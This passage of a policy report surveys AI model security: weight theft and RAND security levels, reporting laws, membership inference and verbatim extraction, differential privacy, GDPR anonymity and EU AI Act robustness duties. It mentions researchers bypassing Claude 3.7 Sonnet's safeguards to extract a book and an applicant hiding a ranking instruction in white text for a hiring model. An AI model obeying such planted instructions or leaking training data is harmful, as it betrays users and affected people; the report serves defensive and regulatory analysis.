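A thief using the full capacity would leave customers without answers for those 29 days, and somebody would notice. Using only a tenth of it would stretch the theft to more than nine months. The protection weakens if the developer runs the model in 100 places with the same cap, because a thief with access to all of them could copy a different part from each and finish in seven hours. The cap is also useless for small models. A scan-reading model with 100 million parameters of four bytes each could be copied in 17 minutes under the same cap. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

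Encryption protects model weights in storage and on the network, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model. In confidential computing, the processor keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. A separate key server releases the decryption key only after the hardware proves which software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The servers still need physical security. In October 2025, the academic project *TEE.fail* extracted secret keys from such protected areas with a device that cost under $1,000 and had to be attached to the server's memory.

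Insiders are hard to stop because they have legitimate access. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had copied confidential files on Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Background checks might not stop an employee like Ding. Requiring a second person to approve each sensitive action and using software to look for unusual copying would make such a theft harder.

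Ding took know-how, which is harder to guard than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can pass on some research insights in a short conversation. Output caps and encryption don't prevent that kind of disclosure.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
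|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
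| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Output caps in hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort the attacker puts into an operation. The strongest states can run more than 100 operations a year at the SL4 level, but only a handful at the SL5 level. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements in 2026.

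The levels give developers and governments a shared vocabulary, but they rest on interviews with 32 experts rather than measured rates of successful break-ins. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a determined state. RAND also says its lists are not a compliance standard, so a regulator who made SL4 compulsory would still have to write the test for it.

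### What the law requires

The European Union has the most specific rules. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. One chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to protect those models and the buildings that house them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying duties on 2 August 2026.

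The chapter's text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has each developer name the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which roughly matches SL3. The developer must include states only if it expects them to attack. An appendix then lists measures:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
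- encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with decryption only into temporary memory
- a review of who has access at least every six months
- background checks on people who could reach the weights
- confidential computing "as appropriate"

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

American federal law has no equivalent, but several states have acted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could describe weak security and still comply.

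New York's RAISE Act covers the same companies and has nearly the same wording on weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened a registration portal in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and the attorney general set up an enforcement team the same month (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

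| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Listed measures or equivalents | None | None |
| When a developer must report stolen weights | Within 5 days | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | Within 72 hours, if the theft causes death or injury |
| Who sees the security details | The EU's AI Office, almost without redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
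| Largest fine in the state law | – | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |

The reporting rules in New York and California have a serious gap. If a foreign government copied a leading model, neither law would require the developer to report it until someone was hurt, which would be too late for officials to prepare. Both legislatures narrowed their bills. An earlier New York Senate version of RAISE counted theft of weights as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires death or injury instead. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists a similar change to SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

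Both states already exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so the risk of exposing a developer's weaknesses is a poor reason to delay reporting until an injury occurs.

### Laboratories' promises, and who can check them

Some developers have published their own security commitments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability it tracks. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy cites RAND's finding that SL5 is out of reach. An accompanying roadmap includes research projects on unconventional ways to secure information, but Anthropic describes its contents as public goals rather than hard commitments.

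The state laws make some of these promises enforceable. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined, and SB 53 also requires compliance. A company that promises SL4 by a fixed date therefore takes a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate" security avoids.

Outsiders can check little beyond whether a framework exists, what it promises and whether its wording has changed. They can't see how many people can reach the weights, whether the register of copies is complete or whether an output cap works. The absence of reported thefts is also weak evidence of security, because copying a file leaves the original in place and, according to RAND, most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years.

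The EU's AI Office is better placed, since the developer must send it a report on its security measures, redacted only where national security law requires it, but the report is still mostly the developer's own account. Illinois goes further with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says this requirement has no counterpart in California or New York. The auditor gets unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while the public gets a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audit will test whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can still pass.

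### When the developer publishes the weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, keeping its remaining copies secret is pointless, though users still need signatures to confirm that they have an unaltered version. The American telecommunications agency NTIA notes that people who run a downloaded model don't have to share their data with its developer, which is a benefit for hospitals, but that the developer therefore can't monitor misuse.

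The EU code's security duties end when the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, and they don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But the comparison can be hard to make. A closed model may be worse than the best open one at programming but better at biology, and the exemption includes no rule for weighing the two. The exemption will also cover more closed models as open models improve.

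Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to recover its training data. An attacker who downloads the model can query it without limit and read the exact probability it assigns to every token, and the developer can't see the attack.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference attacks test whether a particular record was in a model's training set. They rely on models fitting the records they were trained on better than other records. In a strong version, the attacker trains many models on similar data, half with the record and half without it, and checks which group the target model resembles.

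A membership inference attack's true-positive rate is the share of members (records in the training data) that it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. Against an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, their attack identified 27.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 11.2% at 0.001%.

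The second result is more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million took part in a study of a rare disease, and an attacker achieved the same rates against a model trained on the study's data. At the first setting, the attacker would flag 276 participants and 999 other people, and would be right 22% of the time. At the second, the attacker would flag 112 participants and only about 10 other people, and would be right 92% of the time.

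Large language models are harder targets, because they are usually trained on each document only once or a few times among billions. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked models of up to a billion parameters. In realistic settings, given a random document from the training data and a random one from outside it, the attack picked out the training document less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning data is likely to be more exposed, since developers use less of it and often repeat it.

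### Extracting memorised text

A model can also reproduce its training data word for word. Researchers commonly test for this by giving it the start of a passage and checking whether it continues exactly. With downloaded weights, they can calculate the chance of an exact continuation without generating text, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens.

Cooper and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly. An even chance requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token.

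Closed models can also reveal their training data. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and recovered 95.8% of the same book nearly verbatim. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing safeguards. They recovered only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. All four models date from 2025, and the spread suggests that a developer's safeguards greatly affect how much users can extract.

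Repetition in training data strongly increases memorisation, so a model is much more likely to memorise a famous book that appears on the web many times than a patient's letter that appears once, though the letter is not completely safe. Removing duplicates is therefore an easy first defence. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that deduplication made models emit memorised text about ten times less often.

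### Differential privacy

Deduplication and output filters reduce leaks without guaranteeing anything. Differential privacy provides a guarantee by limiting how much any single record can influence the trained model. A training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

P[ *M*(*D*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P[ *M*(*D*′) ∈ *S* ] + δ

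A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Let *S* be all the models for which an attacker would say "this record was in the training set". If the record really was in *D* and is missing from *D*′, the probability on the left is the attacker's true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-positive rate + δ

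No attack can beat this limit, however clever it is. The table ignores δ, which is usually negligible.

| ε | Most members an attack can find at 1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 0.5% |
| 8 | No limit | 29.8% |

At ε = 8 and a 1% false positive rate, the formula limits the attacker's true positive rate to 2,981%, which has no effect because the rate can't exceed 100%. Swapping the two datasets gives a second limit of 99.97%, which barely restricts the attacker. The guarantee is still meaningful against an attacker who accepts very few false positives. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε tells customers almost nothing about how strong the protection is.

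An outsider can use the same formula to catch a false claim about ε. An attack that identifies 27.6% of training set members with a 0.1% false positive rate proves that ε is at least ln(276), or about 5.6. A failed attack doesn't prove that ε is small, because a better attack may exist.

### What the guarantee costs

To train this way, the developer computes the change each example would make to the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise. The noise hides whether any one example was present. It also hides some of what the model should learn, so the developer needs much larger batches and more computing power.

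Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. It guaranteed ε ≤ 2 and found no memorised text in its tests, but the model was much less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 51.8% compared with 73.0%. Google compared VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

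VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If a patient's details appear in two sequences, the effective ε doubles to 4, and the upper limit on an attacker's true positive rate, at a 1% false positive rate, rises from 7.4% to 54.6%. A hospital should therefore calculate the guarantee per patient rather than per scan.

Private fine-tuning reduces accuracy much less. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu and colleagues (2022) reached 87.8% accuracy on a test of logical inference with ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and at ε = 6.7 it sets no useful limit on how much of that data an attacker could identify at a 1% false positive rate.

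A weak guarantee, meaning a large ε, may still be worth having. The formula assumes an attacker who already holds the record and only wants to know whether the developer used it. Reconstructing an unknown scan is much harder. *Reconciling Privacy and Accuracy in AI for Medical Imaging* (Ziller et al., 2024) found that even a very large ε defeated reconstruction attacks with negligible loss of accuracy. The scan reader's maker could reasonably accept a large ε if the main fear is that someone will recover images. A model trained on the rare-disease study needs a small ε, because being in the study reveals the diagnosis.

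### When a model counts as anonymous

European data-protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. Whether the law applies to a trained model depends on whether someone could extract personal data from the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this question in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at Ireland's request.

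The board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting the data directly from it and the likelihood of a user obtaining the data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. They should look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks. If the documents don't show effective measures, a regulator may find that the developer failed to meet its duty of accountability.

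The board gave no number for "insignificant" and no maximum ε. That leaves room for judgement about different models, but a developer can't know in advance whether its tests will satisfy a regulator. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority had argued that language models store no personal data because they hold only mathematical relationships between fragments of words. The extraction results make that hard to defend for passages a model can reproduce.

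Two later copyright rulings reached different conclusions on the similar question of whether a model contains copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court held in November 2025 that an image model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that the model contained reproductions of memorised song lyrics. Neither ruling interprets the GDPR, but the Munich court's reasoning is closer to the board's.

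The EU's Court of Justice has since made anonymity depend more on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), it held that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The weights of a model that reads medical scans might therefore be personal data for the hospital that keeps the patient list, but not for an outside buyer who can't identify the patients. The ruling makes much less difference for a language model that can output a name and address, because these identify the person to any reader.

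In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026, the board and the EU's data-protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the change. It would take effect only if the Parliament and the Council adopted it.

If a model is not anonymous, stealing its weights is a personal-data breach. The developer must normally notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of the theft, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This duty can apply to the developer of a small hospital model that falls far below the thresholds of the EU code and the American state laws.

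## The European Union's product requirements

Data-protection law applies to a model only if the model can reveal something about people, whereas the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for the product itself. It is the only binding law covered so far that lists poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks by name. But the EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, and the standard that would be used to test whether a product meets them is still a draft.

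### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be "resilient" against unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

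The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A system is high-risk if its purpose falls within one of the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws listed in Annex I. The hospital scan reader would normally qualify as a medical device that needs such an assessment. The Act leaves cars to vehicle law and only requires the Commission to take Article 15 into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so the Act doesn't settle whether car makers must test for stickers on stop signs.

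The five verbs cover the whole course of an attack. If the target is a model that reads medical scans, the provider could prevent poisoning by limiting who can add training images, and detect it by searching small patient groups for unusual scans. It might respond by withdrawing the model, and resolve the problem by deleting the bad images and retraining. Having a radiologist read every scan would control the damage in the meantime. Filtering the training data alone would cover only prevention and, at most, detection.

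"Where appropriate" means a provider can leave out measures that don't suit its system, but must still consider them. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must consider the training data, any pre-trained components, the model and its inputs separately. They also note that the Act allows some remaining risk, so a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the provider breached the Act.

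### Whether model extraction is covered

Model extraction fits the opening words of Article 15(5) poorly. A rival that uses the scan reader's answers to copy it doesn't alter the system's use, outputs or performance. If the rival has a valid customer account, it may not even be an "unauthorised" third party.

The article very probably covers model extraction. Its later reference to confidentiality attacks fits extraction better than the earlier wording does, and Nolte and colleagues take that reference to include attempts to extract information about the model as well as its training data. Recital 76, which explains the article but is not binding, also mentions attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, expressly classes model extraction as a confidentiality attack.

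How much protection a provider owes is less clear. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas copying a scan reader mainly reduces its maker's sales. The maker could argue that strict query limits aren't "appropriate" because they don't make patients safer. A regulator could reply that attackers can use a copy to prepare evasion attacks in private. Both arguments tie the duty to the danger to patients, so a developer that wants to protect its revenue has to rely on something other than the Act.

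### Undefined terms and no agreed measure

The Act does not define "robustness", "vulnerability", "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, although Article 15 relies on all of these terms. Nolte and colleagues find "model flaws" especially vague. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a coding mistake, but the other items on Article 15's list are attacks on models that work as their developers designed them. A provider can't tell from the text whether fixing coding mistakes would be enough.

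Article 15 causes further confusion by separating robustness, which concerns accidental errors, from cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attacks. But machine-learning researchers call resistance to attacks "adversarial robustness", so an engineer could easily consult the wrong paragraph. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts both accidents and attacks as cyber threats, yet the AI Act accepts certificates issued under that law as evidence of cybersecurity.

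The two paragraphs also set different levels of protection. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers have more control over accidents than over what attackers do. But an unusual scan can come from a new X-ray machine or from an attacker, and the provider may not know which standard applies until it has found the cause.

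Article 15 also requires organisational measures for robustness, but for cybersecurity it mentions only technical solutions. The omission is odd because requiring a second person to approve new training data is one of the better protections against a dishonest technician.

The Act also does not say how to measure resilience. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy with and without an attack, but the size of the drop depends on how they measure performance. Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 applications, 100 of them from suitable candidates. It normally finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly passes 80 of the other 900, so it is right about 90% of applications. Under attack, it finds 50 suitable candidates and still wrongly passes 80 unsuitable ones. Accuracy drops by three percentage points, to 87%, but the share of suitable candidates it finds drops by 30 points, from 80% to 50%. A provider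 that can choose its measure can report the smaller loss, a practice that Nolte and colleagues call "robustness hacking".

Defenders of such vague wording usually argue that EU product laws set general goals and leave the details to technical standards. A limit measured in grey levels, for example, would make sense for scans but not for job applications. Nolte and colleagues accept this approach and address many of their recommendations to standards writers, though they warn that standards can fall behind the technology.

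### The draft standard

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act. The original deadline was April 2025, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, and a second request moved it to August 2026. The draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment in May 2026, and Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), accepted comments until 15 July. The catalogue entry still lists the draft at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 12 January 2027.

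| Attack | Definition in the draft | Matching tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data, or data the system retrieves while in use | Resistance to poisoning |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating the weights, architecture, training process or pre-trained components | Resistance to poisoning |
| Evasion | Changing the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | Adversarial tests, including assumptions about what the attacker knows |
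| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting training data, model parameters or hidden instructions | Confidentiality tests |
| Model flaws | Exploitable weaknesses in the model's design, configuration or implementation | Exploitation tests |

Under the draft, the provider first identifies the parts of its system that need protection and the relevant threats. It then chooses measures, tests them at set points in the system's life and documents the results. The draft has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five attacks. It also has a section on threats to generative AI.

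The draft addresses some of the criticism. Its definition of a model flaw covers both coding errors and design choices. Its definition of data poisoning is broader than the usual one and would include the fake smartwatch reviews that Chinese chatbots retrieved from the web. But it puts organisational controls in an annex of recommendations, so having a second person approve training data would remain optional.

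The document seems unlikely to settle the question of measurement. Its chapter on testing runs to about three pages, and the acceptance criteria take up part of one. That leaves little room to set an attack budget and pass mark for every product from hiring tools to scan readers, so providers will probably choose many of these values themselves. They can also replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify the choice in their documentation.

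The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. It defines model theft to include copying a model through direct access, but a provider would need those other standards to secure the server that holds the weights.

### From publication to legal effect

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that standards for the Act may skip the usual final vote if the enquiry result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the enquiry will then go into the next version. If the cybersecurity standard takes this route, its first version could be published with weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

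A published standard gains special status under the Act only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. The Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show compliance in some other way.

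So far this has happened for EN 18286, which covers a provider's internal procedures for quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. The standard dates from 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect 94 days later, on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the cybersecurity standard appears on time and its citation takes effect after the same interval, it will gain legal effect in mid-April 2027, about seven and a half months before the first providers need it.

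### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Only biometric systems in that annex, such as remote face recognition, may currently need an outside assessor. The maker of a hiring tool therefore decides whether its own attack tests were good enough, and an authority might not examine those tests until something has gone wrong.

The scan reader gets closer scrutiny, because the body that assesses it under medical device law must also check it against the AI Act. For some other products, existing law lets manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If such a product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if they also apply harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications, for all of the Act's technical requirements.

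A provider that breaches Article 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and €60,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million. Thorough attack testing by outside experts could cost the start-up as much as the fine.

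### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both dates. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The main stated reasons for the change are the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

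| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for Annex I products, such as medical devices |

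If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

This exemption could discourage security improvements. If a provider retrains an old model to resist a new attack, that might count as a significant change, and all the high-risk requirements would then apply to the system. The provider could avoid those requirements by leaving the model vulnerable. The Commission could remove this incentive by stating in its guidelines that retraining purely for security doesn't count as a significant change.

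The Digital Omnibus could also weaken Article 15 for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because other product laws already give equal or better protection. If it limits them for medical devices, the scan reader's protection against poisoning could depend on general device rules that were not written to address poisoning.

### General-purpose models

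Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them against attacks and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. A recital mentions accidental leaks, model theft and ways around safety measures. Providers can use the Code of Practice's security chapter to show that they comply.

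The "adequate" protection that Article 55 requires is probably no weaker than the "appropriate" protection that Article 15 demands, although Nolte and colleagues raise the question. The French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act use the same word in both places. Article 55 differs more clearly in that it includes no duty of robustness against accidents.

General-purpose models below the systemic-risk level have no cybersecurity duty under the Act. A developer who builds a high-risk system on one of them has to deal with any backdoor in the model.

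### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own rules, so it doesn't cover the scan reader. It does cover a hiring program that employers install on their computers, but probably not one they use only through a web browser, because the Act covers remote data processing only as part of a product.

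If a high-risk AI system is covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and meets the latter's essential requirements, authorities treat it as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) welcomes this rule because it gives technical content to the AI Act's open-ended term "cybersecurity". The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, and the provider generally still follows the AI Act's assessment procedure.

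The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements concern software in general. One requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Hardly any image classifier could comply if adversarial examples count as such vulnerabilities, but if they don't count, a classifier could comply and still be easy to fool.

Prighter's *Chapter 1* sets out a further legal condition meant to close this gap. The product's declaration of conformity must show that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires. The European Commission's *Recital 77* adds that the risk assessment should consider attempts to alter an AI system's behaviour, including by data poisoning. A provider therefore can't use the shortcut to ignore attacks on its model. But it also has to work out what Article 15 requires, an uncertainty the shortcut might otherwise have removed.

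### A hiring tool built on a purchased model

Suppose a small French company buys access to a large language model, fine-tunes it on employers' past decisions and sells the result as a tool for ranking job applicants. The company is the provider of a high-risk system. The employers who use the tool are "deployers" and have lighter duties, such as following its instructions and overseeing its use.

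The company has to consider several attacks. The purchased model may contain a backdoor. Someone with access to an employer's records could poison the fine-tuning data, and a user might get the model to reveal other applicants' details. An applicant might also hide an instruction to rank their application first in white text on a white page.

Nolte and colleagues propose treating such a weakness as specific to AI if replacing the model with a fixed-rule program would remove it. A program that only counted years of experience would ignore the hidden instruction, so that weakness is specific to AI. A stolen administrator's password would work against either system, so it is not an AI-specific weakness.

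The company can test its own data and inputs, but it needs the supplier's help with the model. The AI Act therefore requires a written agreement between them on the information, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply. Under the Digital Omnibus, either side can be fined for breaching this duty. A useful agreement would cover the model's lineage, the results of any backdoor scans, the signing of any model files the supplier provides, and advance notice of changes. A small company may struggle to get all this from a much larger supplier.

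The rule is harder to apply if the company downloads an open model instead. The Act exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. On a literal reading, the French company would need an agreement with a developer that may never have heard of it.

If the company instead adapts a finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, for hiring, the chatbot's original provider must supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Cautious providers will probably include this ban in their standard terms, which would leave honest customers with fewer systems to build on.

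If the company first sells its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15. If it starts in January 2028, it has to meet all the requirements from the first sale.

### Reporting an attack

The company may also have to report attacks under more than one law.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
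| What triggers a report | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Serious harm, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | A serious incident involving the model |
| Deadline | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 in some cases | Without undue delay |
| Who receives it | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | A national authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | The AI Office |
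| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not yet effective in practice | In force |

Until this year, companies mostly disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready*. Manufacturers must now file reports through ENISA's online platform, an obligation that began more than a year before the Cyber Resilience Act's other requirements. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists a 14-day deadline for a final report. For a vulnerability, the 14 days run from the release of a fix, which suits ordinary software better than a model that may have no complete fix.

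The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that define such systems don't apply until then. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's model, for example, will then normally report to a national authority. If the model's supplier built the tool itself, it would report to the AI Office, which supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

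The two laws would treat attacks on the hiring tool differently. If poisoned data made it reject women, this would probably be a serious incident under the AI Act, because it breaches discrimination law. The company might not notice, though, because the rejections could look like the ordinary bias of past employers. An applicant's hidden text probably isn't a serious incident, but it might count as active exploitation of a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act. If so, the company would have 24 hours to send a warning, even if the hidden text had worked only once and nobody had lost a job because of it.

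## Codes, guidance and procurement in other countries

Outside the European Union and China, few governments require companies to protect AI models against poisoning, evasion or extraction. Most have published advice. Britain turned its advice into a European standard, while the United States relies on technical guidance and defence contracts. South Korea's general AI law includes fines but doesn't name any of the three attacks.

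### From a British code to a European standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first consulted on a draft code with 12 principles. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, mostly from organisations. Of these responses, 80% supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and then base an international standard on it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%, though agreeing was easy because nobody would have to follow the code.

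The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. The same day, DSIT (2025) announced that it would submit the text to ETSI, a European standards body in which Britain still takes part, and later update the code to match what ETSI produced.

ETSI published the requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The text then went through an approval procedure from September to December to become a full European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

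Adoption of EN 304 223 by a national standards body doesn't oblige any company to follow it. The European Commission also hasn't cited the standard in the Official Journal, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the AI Act.

The standard has 13 principles in five phases.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Staff awareness of threats; 2. Security as a design goal; 3. Threat assessment and risk management; 4. Human responsibility |
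| Secure development | 5. Tracking and protecting assets; 6. Secure infrastructure; 7. Secure supply chain; 8. Records of data, models and prompts; 9. Testing |
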